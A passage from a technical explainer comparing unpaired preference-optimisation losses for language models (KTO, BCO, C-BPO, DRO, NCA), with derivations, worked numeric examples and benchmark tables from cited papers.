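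Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses with this property, but apply them to pairs. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of them. With no swaps, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 63.3 percent against reference answers, compared with 60.3 for DPO. With 40 percent of the pairs swapped, the rates fell to 60.7 and 55.5. On a second dataset, Anthropic HH, the sigmoid loss's lead grew from 1.3 points to 2.5. Part of its advantage therefore existed without the swaps, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors.

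This is reasonable support for the curve but only indirect support for KTO, which uses z0 instead of a second answer. The proof also assumes that errors are random, though Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators are more likely to make mistakes when answers are close in quality. Their losses also recover only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another.

### Does a blunt increase make no progress?

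Ethayarajh and colleagues give an intuition for the role of z0. If the policy raises the reward of a desirable answer "in a blunt manner", the KL divergence also rises and the loss does not improve. This is supposed to force the policy to learn exactly what makes the answer good, so that r can rise while z0 stays flat.

The value of the KTO loss doesn't change when an update raises the implied rewards of a desirable answer and of the mismatched answers used to estimate z0 by the same amount. Suppose the desirable answer has r = 5 and z0 = 2, which gives a loss of 0.426. Adding 5 to all of these rewards keeps r − z0 at 3 and the loss at 0.426. Adding 5 to only the desirable answer's reward lowers the loss to 0.310.

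But the gradient does not contain this information. Each update treats z0 as a constant, so the desirable answer pushes in the direction of ∇log π(y|x) regardless of how the update would change z0. After the blunt update, the strength of this push is still 0.0244, so the next update pushes just as hard. After the targeted update, it falls to 0.0214. A rising z0 therefore keeps the push strong instead of penalizing the blunt change.

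The teaching example in GitHub's *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a copy of the KTO code library kept by one of KTO's designers, implements the intuition literally. This deliberately fake KTO subtracts the good answers' average log ratio from each good answer's log ratio and lets the gradient flow through that average. Unlike in real KTO, the gradients cancel completely if all the good answers in a batch have the same positive log ratio, so raising those ratios together does not lower the loss.

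In practice, the undesirable examples are mostly what keeps KTO from raising the probability of answers indiscriminately. An update that does so also raises the probability of bad answers, which increases the loss on those examples. Probabilities must also add up to 1, so the policy can't raise every possible answer at once. The reference point z0 only adjusts how much each example contributes to the gradient.

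Ethayarajh and colleagues block the gradient through z0 because this makes training more stable. They add that z0 "exists purely to control the loss saturation", which describes it more accurately than the intuition does. Liu and colleagues repeat this description, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which adapts KTO to another type of language model, also treats z0 as a constant. Blocking the gradient probably makes little difference when the data are balanced. If it weren't blocked, desirable examples would push z0 down and undesirable ones would push it up, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

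### Removing parts of the loss

The experiment with Zephyr-β-SFT and UltraFeedback, which tested the shape of the value function, also tested KTO without z0 and without the reference model. The table also includes win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
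| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with the log-sigmoid curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

Fixing z0 at 0 lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. The estimate should matter here because the starting model's SFT had used a different dataset, UltraChat. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the altered versions "significantly worse" but give no margins of error for these scores. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test on 200 problems. On a test that size, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the GSM8K drop could easily be chance. Scores fell on all four benchmarks, so estimating z0 probably helps, but the benefit looks small.

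The log-sigmoid curve did much worse on three of the four benchmarks, with an 11-point drop on GSM8K. It differs from the standard curve mainly in how hard it pushes on answers that have gone wrong, so this result suggests that ignoring such answers works better, at least on UltraFeedback. The TydiQA results suggest the opposite, since standard KTO lost 5 points there compared with SFT and the log-sigmoid version lost none.

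A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so z0 and the reference model both drop out of the gradient. Training raises the log probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, and it can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making bad answers less probable. The straight line protects against random label errors as the sigmoid does, so that protection can't explain why the sigmoid works here. The sigmoid also levels off eventually, which seems to matter more. With β = 0.01 the sigmoid is almost straight over a range of about a hundred in r, yet KTO with that setting scored 54.0 on GSM8K and 49.8 on BBH. The straight line's collapse to 6.1 on BBH may therefore have come from answers that training pushed extremely far.

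Ethayarajh and colleagues run KTO without a reference model by assuming that the reference gives every answer the same probability. r − z0 then becomes log π(y|x) plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. (The paper has a minus sign before the entropy, but the algebra gives a plus.) This version saves the memory a second model would need, and it still did well on BBH. But it was more sensitive to the loss weights than standard KTO. The scores in the table used λ_D = 1.75, and moving to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered GSM8K and BBH by several points.

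### Settings in practice

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO is most sensitive to the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. The best value for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best value for DPO. For models with around 8 billion parameters, they recommend starting from 5e-6 (0.000005), compared with a DPO default of 5e-7. They attribute the difference to r − z0, which tends to be much smaller in KTO than the corresponding quantity in DPO, so the updates have to be more aggressive. If the rate is too high, the implied rewards of both good and bad answers fall. Ideally, only the rewards of bad answers fall, while those of good answers rise, or stay flat if the reference model is already strong.

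Other guidance on the learning rate differs. Hugging Face sets a default of 1e-6 and advises against going higher for most models at β = 0.1, although it allows a range from 5e-7 to 5e-6 overall. The sample command in the HALOs code library uses 5e-6 at the same β. Liu and colleagues used 5e-6 for both KTO and DPO in their offline runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct, so they did not follow the rule of 2 to 10 times. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not follow their own recommendation in most of their experiments either. They used DPO's default rate for every method to keep the comparison even, so KTO might have scored higher at the rate they recommend for it.

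β depends on the starting model. The default is 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a value from 0.01 up to 0.1 if the model has already trained on the same data, and a value above 0.1, up to 0.5, if it is already very good, for example after earlier preference training. The table shows their settings for UltraFeedback, all with a learning rate of 5e-6 and equal weights. The last column follows from the gradient formula and gives the distance between r and z0 at which an example's push falls to half its maximum.

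| Starting model | Training | β | Distance to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SFT, then KTO | 0.05 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO only | 0.10 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | KTO only | 0.25 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | SFT, then KTO | 0.10 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | KTO only | 0.50 | 3.5 |

A large β makes examples saturate after a small change, which protects a good model's existing abilities. A setting that does better on one benchmark can do worse on another. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, KTO alone with β = 0.50 had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than SFT followed by KTO (16.6 against 13.0) but a much lower BBH score (20.4 against 32.4).

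A very small β brings KTO close to SFT when the data contain only good answers, because every example then keeps nearly its maximum weight and the gradient is nearly a constant times that of SFT. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on good answers alone, KTO with β = 0.01 averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, almost the same as the 29.7 from SFT, while β = 0.1 gave 31.1.

The microbatch must hold at least two examples, because estimating z0 requires pairing each prompt with an answer from another example. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per microbatch. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 8 to 128 examples per update and used 32 in their experiments.

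## Alignment as binary classification

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), from Jung and colleagues, trains a language model on single answers, each labeled good or bad. The model doubles as a classifier that should output 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Jung and colleagues prove that the usual loss for such a classifier is always larger than the DPO loss. Reducing the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even if the data contain no comparisons.

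A classifier typically computes a score, called a logit, and the function σ turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50 percent and a logit of 2 gives 88 percent. BCO needs no extra network for this, because it uses the scaled implied reward β · r(x, y) as the logit. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. For a good answer it is

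−log σ( β · r(x, y) )

and for a bad answer it is

−log( 1 − σ( β · r(x, y) ) ) = −log σ( −β · r(x, y) )

BCO adds the average loss over the good answers to the average loss over the bad ones. At the first step every r is zero, so the classifier gives every answer a 50 percent chance of being good.

### Why the loss bounds DPO's

Take a good answer y_w and a bad answer y_l to the same prompt, and write a = β · r(x, y_w) and b = −β · r(x, y_l). Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the two cross-entropy terms add up to the log of a product:

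(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

The sum a + b is β · r(x, y_w) − β · r(x, y_l), the gap in the DPO loss. The log of the first two terms on the right is therefore the DPO loss for this pair. The other two terms are positive, so the cross-entropy is larger.

Each cross-entropy term involves only one answer. The average over pairs therefore splits into an average over good answers and an average over bad ones, and nobody needs to know which answers belonged together. But both classes must come from the same distribution of prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up data would consist mostly of writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly of coding prompts, so the two averages would no longer describe one set of pairs, and the proof would not apply. (The 2024 version of their paper corrects for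 this by reweighting the bad answers with an estimated density ratio.)

An upper bound also doesn't guarantee that both losses favour the same policy. Suppose raters compare answers A and B and prefer A three times out of four. The DPO loss is lowest when the scaled rewards differ by log 3, or 1.10, which reproduces the 75 percent. If these pairs are split into single labels, A is labelled good three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The best logits are then log 3 and −log 3, which differ by 2.20. A gap of that size corresponds to raters preferring A nine times out of ten, so training on the bound would exaggerate their preference.

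### The reward shift

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a constant δ, the reward shift, from every logit. Now a = β · r(x, y_w) − δ and b = δ − β · r(x, y_l). The shift cancels in a + b, so the DPO loss stays the same and the proof holds for any δ. Only the excess, e^(−a) + e^(−b), changes. The product of these two terms depends only on a + b, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting a = b gives

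δ = ( β · r(x, y_w) + β · r(x, y_l) ) / 2

Unpaired data have no matching answer to put into this formula, so BCO uses the midpoint of the two class averages:

δ = ½ · (average of β · r over good answers) + ½ · (average of β · r over bad answers)

Jung and colleagues keep a moving average of δ across batches for stability. The excess they measured during training was lower with the shift than without it.

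In this example, a good answer has a scaled reward of −1 and a bad answer has −3. Both are less probable under the policy than under the reference model, but the policy still ranks them correctly. The midpoint of the two rewards is −2. The table gives the losses for the pair and each answer's push, which is the size of the factor multiplying ∇log π(y|x) in the gradient, in units of β.

| Loss | Value | Push on good answer | Push on bad answer |
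|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Cross-entropy, no shift | 1.362 | 0.731 | 0.047 |
| Cross-entropy, δ = −2 | 0.627 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| KTO, z0 = 0 | 0.778 | 0.197 | 0.045 |

The shift cuts the cross-entropy by more than half. It also makes the upward push on the good answer equal to the downward push on the bad one, as in DPO. Without the shift, the classifier already labels the bad answer as bad with high confidence, so training acts mainly on the good one.

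KTO can't make this adjustment because it replaces any negative estimate of z0 with zero. At β = 0.1, the scaled rewards of −1 and −3 correspond to implied rewards of −10 and −30, which have a midpoint of −20. With z0 at zero, the good answer counts as a loss and gets more than four times the push of the bad one. If z0 could fall to −20, both pushes would be 0.197.

Equal pushes are not always better, however, because a good answer that has lost probability should arguably get the stronger push. BCO gives up some control over the level of the rewards because δ follows them down. For example, scaled rewards of −1 and −3 with δ = −2 produce the same loss as rewards of 1 and −1 with δ = 0. If training lowers the rewards of all answers equally and δ falls by the same amount, the BCO loss doesn't change. The DPO loss also doesn't change when all rewards fall equally.

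BCO constrains the level of each prompt's rewards relative to other prompts' rewards, because all prompts share one δ. Suppose δ is 0 and the rewards for one prompt's good and bad answers have fallen to −1 and −3. BCO pushes the good answer's reward up with weight 0.731 and the bad answer's down with weight 0.047, so training mainly raises the good answer's reward. DPO's loss depends only on the gap of 2 between the rewards, so it would push both with equal weight, in opposite directions.

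Sharing one δ raises the loss when prompts differ for legitimate reasons. In the earlier example with β = 1, the best implied rewards were 0.380 and −0.620 on prompt A, and 0.918 and −0.082 on prompt B. Their midpoints are −0.120 and 0.418, while the shared δ is 0.149. The cross-entropy per pair is then 0.965, compared with 0.948 if each prompt had its own δ. The loss is only slightly higher, but BCO leaves the prompt-offset problem unsolved because it replaces an offset for each prompt with one number for the whole dataset.

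Version 0.12.1 of TRL computed δ as "the moving average of all implicit rewards", according to Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*. This equals the midpoint only if the classes are the same size. If there are nine good answers with reward −1 for every bad one with reward −3, the overall average is −1.2, while the midpoint is −2. Using the average instead of the midpoint raises the total cross-entropy for one good and one bad answer from 0.627 to 0.751. By version 1.12.0, Hugging Face had placed the BCO trainer among TRL's experimental features.

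### Learning from answers on the wrong side

BCO and KTO differ most on answers whose implied reward contradicts their label. For a good answer, the BCO gradient is

−β · σ( δ − β · r ) · ∇log π(y|x)

If both reference points are zero and λ_D = 1, the KTO gradient for a good answer is the BCO gradient multiplied by σ(β · r). This factor approaches zero when the policy has made the answer far less likely than it was under the reference model. For a bad answer the factor is σ(−β · r), which approaches zero when the policy has made the answer far more likely. KTO's gradient is therefore close to zero on the answers that the policy gets most wrong, while BCO's is close to its maximum.

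This helps BCO learn hard examples with correct labels, but it does damage when the label is wrong. Suppose β = 0.1 and both reference points are zero. A bad answer that someone marked as good has r = −40, and a correctly labelled good answer has r = 20. BCO pushes 8 times as hard on the mislabelled answer as on the correct one, while KTO pushes only about a sixth as hard.

Random errors in a minority of the labels only weaken KTO's gradient, but with BCO they limit how far the classes can separate. If 10 percent of the labels on a certain kind of good answer are wrong, the cross-entropy is lowest when the scaled reward is log 9, or 2.2, above δ. Beyond that point, the wrong labels lower the reward more than the correct ones raise it. The limit also has a benefit, because it keeps the policy from moving ever further on uncertain evidence.

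Ethayarajh and colleagues' version of KTO with the log-sigmoid curve comes close to a direct test, because it has BCO's gradient with z0 in place of δ. It scored 11 points below standard KTO on GSM8K, which supports KTO's neglect of such answers. But that experiment left out BCO's reward shift, and Jung and colleagues find that BCO with the shift performs about as well as DPO on paired data. Which gradient is better probably depends on how many labels are wrong and how many correct examples are hard to learn.

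### When KTO's reference point falls to zero

KTO's reference point can also stop adapting. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that the estimate of z0 "will quickly approach zero" if SFT has already used the same good answers. KTO then compares every answer with the fixed reference model. The estimate is zero whether the average log ratio of the mismatched answers is zero or negative. BCO's δ can still change, because it follows the rewards of the labelled answers up or down.

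Jung and colleagues used this setup when they compared BCO with KTO on paired data. They first ran SFT on the chosen answers, which then served as KTO's desirable examples. KTO may therefore have run with a reference point close to zero, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods differ when SFT uses other data or is skipped.

### The classifier loss on paired data

Several groups use BCO's loss even though they have paired answers. Mixed Preference Optimization, a method for models that handle both images and text, combines three losses. According to *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the DPO loss trains the model to recognize which of two answers is better, the BCO loss trains it to recognize whether each answer is good in absolute terms, and an SFT loss trains it to produce the preferred answer.

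*CoRe* (2026) applies this mixture to a model that rewrites queries for a video search engine. The aim was to prevent a known failure of DPO, in which the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability. The mixed loss prevented this, but that doesn't show that BCO was responsible, because the SFT term also directly raises the probability of chosen answers. BCO can keep the rewards from falling overall only if its threshold δ stays fixed or lags behind them, because a δ that closely tracks the midpoint between the two classes' rewards will fall with them.

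Lin and Han make a more specific case for classification in *Surgical Post-Training* (2026). They had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems, then used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to correct the faulty steps in its failed solutions while changing as little as possible. This produced about 4,000 pairs of solutions that share most of their text. Lin and Han argue that a ranking is the wrong target because a mathematical solution is either right or wrong. DPO can lower its loss just by making the wrong solution less likely. In their DPO run, the reward of wrong solutions fell steeply late in training, while that of correct ones no longer rose steadily.

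Lin and Han also trained on the correct solutions alone, using only the good-answer half of the unshifted cross-entropy, −log σ(β · r). Ordinary SFT on the same solutions steadily reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, measured by the IFEval benchmark, while the classifier loss preserved it as well as DPO did. They attribute this to the factor σ(−β · r) in the gradient, which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.000045 at a scaled reward of 10. The policy therefore almost stops changing to fit a solution once it has clearly learned it.

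The good-answer half of the loss was not enough by itself, because training on correct solutions also raised the probability of the wrong ones, which shared much of their text. The bad-answer half counteracts this by pushing down the wrong solution, and the opposing pushes on the shared text partly cancel. Lin and Han tried the full loss with and without the shift δ. They describe it as reinforcing correct solutions and suppressing wrong ones independently. That is strictly true only without δ, because a moving δ makes the push on each class depend on the rewards of the other.

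### When there are no bad labels

Some datasets contain good examples but none marked as bad. A person's past reviews or posts, for example, show how that person writes but include no rejected alternatives. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends BCO to this case with a method called C-BPO, which treats the target user's texts as good examples and uses other users' texts to identify what sets the target user apart.

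Ma and colleagues treat other users' texts as unlabelled. Labelling them all as bad would be simpler, but users have a lot in common. For example, they write grammatical sentences, and their headlines summarize the article. Penalizing all of the other users' texts would teach the model to avoid these shared qualities too, a problem that Ma and colleagues call preference overlap. To avoid it, they borrow a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some examples are known positives and the rest are an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives.

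Suppose a share α of the unlabelled texts would suit the target user and the rest would not. Let ℓ− = −log σ(δ − β · r) be the loss for treating a text as bad. Its average over the unlabelled texts is then a mixture:

average over unlabelled = α · (average over suitable) + (1 − α) · (average over unsuitable)

If the target user's own texts are representative of the suitable ones, they can stand in for the first average on the right. Rearranging gives the average over unsuitable texts, although nobody has identified a single one:

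average over unsuitable = ( average over unlabelled − α · average over target user ) / (1 − α)

For example, suppose α is 0.4 and ℓ− averages 0.9 over the unlabelled texts and 1.5 over the target user's texts. The estimate is then (0.9 − 0.4 × 1.5) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. This is consistent with the unlabelled average, since 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9.

C-BPO adds this estimate to BCO's ordinary loss for the target user's texts, but replaces the estimate with zero if it is negative. The estimate can be negative, even though a true average of ℓ− can't, because the policy can increase the subtracted term without limit by raising the probability of the target user's texts. Without the replacement, training could lower the loss forever by memorizing those texts.

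The correction also changes how hard the model trains on the target user. With t = β · r − δ, the push on one of that user's texts, in units of β, is

σ(−t) + ( α / (1 − α) ) · σ(t)

as long as the estimate is positive. Ordinary BCO has only the first term, which fades as the model learns the text. At α = 0.5 the two terms always add up to 1, so the push never fades and the gradient is a constant multiple of SFT's. Part of C-BPO's effect may therefore come from stronger training on the user's own texts, in addition to gentler treatment of everyone else's.

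To estimate α, Ma and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then train a small classifier to tell the target user's texts from other users' texts. Their estimate is the classifier's average score on the other users' texts divided by its average score on held-out texts from the target user. Average scores of 0.24 and 0.8, for instance, would give an estimate of 0.3.

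The theory fits personalization only loosely. It assumes that some of the unlabelled examples come from the target user's distribution, but other people wrote all of them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the mixture is one of features, some shared and some individual. α is then a correction factor with no true value to check it against.

They tested the method on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote. All three methods with labels used equal numbers of texts from the target user and from others.

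| Task | SFT on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than SFT on every task, so with these two methods, labelling other users' texts as bad was worse than not using them. C-BPO beat SFT on every task. Its lead over a DPO-based method that generates its own rejected answers was smaller, between 0.006 and 0.020.

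Two further experiments support overlap as the explanation. When Ma and colleagues chose other users whose texts closely resembled the target user's, KTO and BCO got worse, and C-BPO worked best with a higher α. They also measured how training changed the probability the model gave to other users' texts within a group of similar users. BCO lowered it considerably, and C-BPO lowered it much less.

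More unlabelled data did not always help. When less than half of the target user's history was available, using 1.5 texts from others for each of the user's own gave worse results than using equal numbers. Ma and colleagues also found that δ drifted towards the larger class, which they fixed by keeping a separate moving average for each class and taking the midpoint. Jung and colleagues define δ by the same formula, so the drift comes from averaging all rewards together, not from BCO's definition.

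ROUGE measures resemblance to the user's past writing, which may differ from what the user would like to receive from an assistant. C-BPO also requires collecting other people's raw texts in one place, so it doesn't suit systems that keep each user's data on their own device.

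## Regressing on the label with a baseline for each prompt

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, learns a baseline for each prompt, whereas KTO and BCO use one baseline for many prompts. DRO treats the label as a number, for example 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and trains the policy so that its implied rewards fit these numbers.

### The loss and the update

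For the best policy, the implied reward is R/β minus the prompt offset. Multiplying by β and writing V(x) for β · log Z(x) gives

R(x, y) − V(x) = β · r(x, y)

This holds for every answer to every prompt. DRO takes the difference between the two sides and minimizes its square,

½ · average over the data of ( R(x, y) − V(x) − β · r(x, y) )²

over the policy and V together. V is a second neural network that turns a prompt into a number. (The paper writes τ for β.)

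The best policy and the true V make every term zero, which is the lowest possible loss. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other pair does this, provided that the data source and the reference model can produce exactly the same set of answers. If the loss is zero on every answer, the policy must equal π_ref · exp(R/β) / exp(V/β). These probabilities must add up to 1, so V must be β · log Z(x).

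If the data has only one answer for a prompt, and that answer has reward 1, then setting V = 1 and leaving the policy unchanged gives zero loss.

The practical algorithm, DRO-V, updates both networks at once. A gradient step moves the policy along e · ∇log π(y|x) and V along e · ∇V(x), where e is the difference inside the square. Richemond and colleagues divide out a factor β from the policy's gradient because training works better without it. For example, if V is 0.3 and training has just begun, so r is 0, a good answer has e = 0.7, which raises both its probability and V, while a bad answer has e = −0.3, which lowers both.

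DRO gives each answer a target and pushes the answer back if it overshoots, whereas KTO has no target and pushes good answers up until its curve flattens. DRO's push also keeps growing with distance from the target. With β = 0.1 and V = 0.5, a good answer at r = −40 has e = 4.5, nine times its value at r = 0. KTO nearly ignores such an answer, and BCO limits the push, so a wrong label can do more damage in a single DRO update. Random errors do less harm on average, because a squared loss fits the mean label. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the gap between good and bad shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect on the best policy as a larger β.

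### Why the baseline has to be right

In ordinary reinforcement learning, V only makes updates less noisy, and errors in it average out. In DRO, errors in V don't average out, because the answers come from a fixed dataset.

Suppose 90 percent of the logged answers to a prompt are bad, but the policy now writes bad answers only half the time. If V is too low, every logged answer gets an extra upward push. Bad answers are more common in the log than in the policy's own output, so these pushes don't cancel, and the policy drifts towards the log's bad answers despite their labels. If V is too high, the policy drifts away from whatever the log contains. Leaving V out also means that, with rewards of 1 and 0, a bad answer starts with e = 0, so its label initially has no effect on the policy.

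The two example prompts show the effect of a shared baseline. With β = 1, the correct values of V are the offsets, 0.620 and 0.082. The last row of the table gives the policy that minimizes the DRO loss when V is fixed at their average, 0.351, for both prompts and the answers are sampled from the reference model.

| Probability of good answers | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.050 |
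| Best policy | 0.731 | 0.125 |
| Policy trained with the shared baseline | 0.694 | 0.219 |

Training changes the model too little on the easy prompt and too much on the hard one. On prompt B, where nearly all the logged answers are bad, V is too high, so training lowers the probability of those answers too much. In this example the lost probability can only go to good answers, but a real language model could move it to any other text, including text worse than anything in the data.

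Richemond and colleagues bound the damage. The log of the ratio between the resulting policy and the best one is at most 2/β times the largest value of

| (error in V) · (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) |

where μ is the distribution that produced the data, and the error is the gap between the V in use and the V that would fit the resulting policy best. A wrong baseline is harmless if the policy still resembles the data, and the bound loosens as the two diverge or as β shrinks.

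KTO's z0 is a KL divergence, so it does not estimate this offset. At the optimum, the offset equals the policy's average reward divided by β, minus that divergence, which gives 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620 on prompt A and 0.125 − 0.043 = 0.082 on prompt B. Even a perfect z0 would therefore supply only one of the two quantities DRO needs.

### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback with two T5 models, T5-L (770 million parameters) and T5-XL (3 billion). T5 is an older design in which one half of the network encodes the prompt and the other half generates the answer. PaLM 2, another language model, judged the answers side by side.

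| Win rate | T5-L | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the SFT model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the SFT model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The head-to-head results have standard deviations of about one point, so DRO-V's lead is clear, but it is smaller on the larger model.

DRO-V trained on UltraFeedback's numerical scores, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while KTO received only a label, "good" if the score was above the average of its batch of 32 and "bad" otherwise. That average varies by about 0.18 between batches, so an answer with a middling score could be labeled good in one batch and bad in another.

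KTO benefited from a search over β, while DRO-V used its default of 1.0. KTO's win rates against the SFT model were 63.5 percent at β = 0.1, 61.9 at 1.0 and 67.5 at 5.0. The best value was fifty times KTO's usual default and the largest tried, so a larger one might have done better. With β = 5, an answer's push falls by half once r is 0.35 from z0, so KTO did best when it stopped learning from each answer very early. The search did not cover the learning rate, the setting to which Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO most sensitive.

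An ablation compared DRO-V, which learns a separate baseline for each prompt, with a version that used one value per batch. After 10,000 training steps on T5-L, a quarter of the full run, DRO-V won 76.6 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, and the shared-value version won 72.1 percent. When the two were compared directly, DRO-V won 54.9 percent of the time. Separate baselines therefore help, but they explain only part of DRO-V's lead over KTO, because the shared-value version also beat KTO's best result of 67.5 percent. The rest presumably comes from the squared loss, the finer scores or KTO's settings.

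Using one network for both the policy and V mattered more, cutting the win rate to between 55 and 58 percent. DRO-V was less sensitive to its learning rates. Changing V's rate alone between 0.00001 and 0.0005 moved the win rate only from 76.8 to 79.1 percent. DRO-P, a policy-only version that replaces V with statistics of the whole batch, beat the SFT model but not DRO-V.

These results alone provide little evidence about current chat models. Richemond and colleagues call their study limited in tasks and scale, and their sample answers are weak. In one, the DRO-V model describes the wires in an Ethernet cable as insulators. When asked whether a product review is good or bad, the KTO model answers "Good Review", while the DRO-V model writes a paragraph and concludes that the reviewer is ambivalent. The reported win rates are also not corrected for length.

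Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, where they used DRO and KTO as baselines for their own method. They sampled 20 solutions to each training problem from two 7-billion-parameter models and marked each solution right or wrong. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems.

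| Training | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen2.5, GSM8K | Qwen2.5, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on correct solutions only | 53.6 | 21.7 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 18.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

DRO beat KTO in every column, and this time the gap can't be due to a difference between scores and labels. But KTO also did worse in every column than simply running SFT on the correct solutions, so it may have been run with poor settings. On Qwen2.5, DRO did worse than SFT too.

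### Can V learn from one answer per prompt?

For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of R − β · r over the logged answers to x. At the start of training r is 0, so V(x) is the expected label. If the answers come from the reference model, the expected label is 0.5 on prompt A and 0.05 on prompt B. A thumbs-up then has e = 0.5 on prompt A, the easy one, and e = 0.95 on prompt B, the hard one. This is right, since an unexpected success should count for more.

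With one answer per prompt, V can learn the expected label only by generalizing from similar prompts. DRO can therefore use a lone thumbs-up if the rest of the dataset contains both labels on comparable prompts. If every label is a thumbs-up, V = 1 everywhere and the policy doesn't change. The policy also doesn't change if the V network memorizes each prompt's label, because that leaves no error for the policy to correct. Neither experiment tested training with one answer per prompt. Ji and colleagues had 20 answers per problem, and UltraFeedback has four per prompt.

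Learning V can also make training unstable. *FlowRL* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that trains a network for log Z(x) alongside the policy, using a similar squared loss. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found gradients above a million in 55 of FlowRL's 421 training steps. They argue that the policy starts from a pretrained model, while the new network must learn a complicated quantity from scratch in a few hundred updates. Replacing the network's output with random numbers gave an average accuracy of 36.19 percent, compared with 35.61 percent for the learned values.

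That last result doesn't apply to DRO. FlowRL samples its answers from the policy, so errors in the baseline largely average out, and noise can work as well as a trained network. DRO trains on logged answers, so the same noise would bias the policy. The mismatch in starting points is a more general worry, although DRO-V showed no sign of it at T5's scale.

Liu, Xu and colleagues replace the network with an average over a group of answers to the same prompt. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes using the group's mean reward as a simpler estimate of V. This estimate can be far too low for offline use. On prompt B with β = 0.1, the reference model's mean reward is 0.05, while the correct V is 0.701.

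### Estimating the offset from several answers

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) avoids a V network by scoring several answers to each prompt. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) starts with the task of classifying whether an answer came from the best policy or from the reference model. If both sources are equally likely, the probability that the answer came from the best policy is σ(r), where r is the best policy's implied reward. A perfect classifier therefore determines the best policy.

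Nobody can sample from the best policy, so NCA reweights the answers it has. For K answers with rewards R_1 to R_K, the loss is

−Σ_i [ w_i · log σ(β · r_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−β · r_i) ]

where w_i is exp(R_i/α) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all K answers. Here α sets the pull towards the reference model, and β only scales the classifier's output (the theory has β = 1). The first term pushes an answer up in proportion to its weight, and the second pushes every answer down equally. They balance when

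β · r_i = R_i/α − log( average of exp(R_j/α) over the K answers )

The last term is the prompt offset, estimated from the K answers. With K = 1 it cancels the reward exactly, so the target is r = 0 whether the label is good or bad, and NCA learns nothing from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

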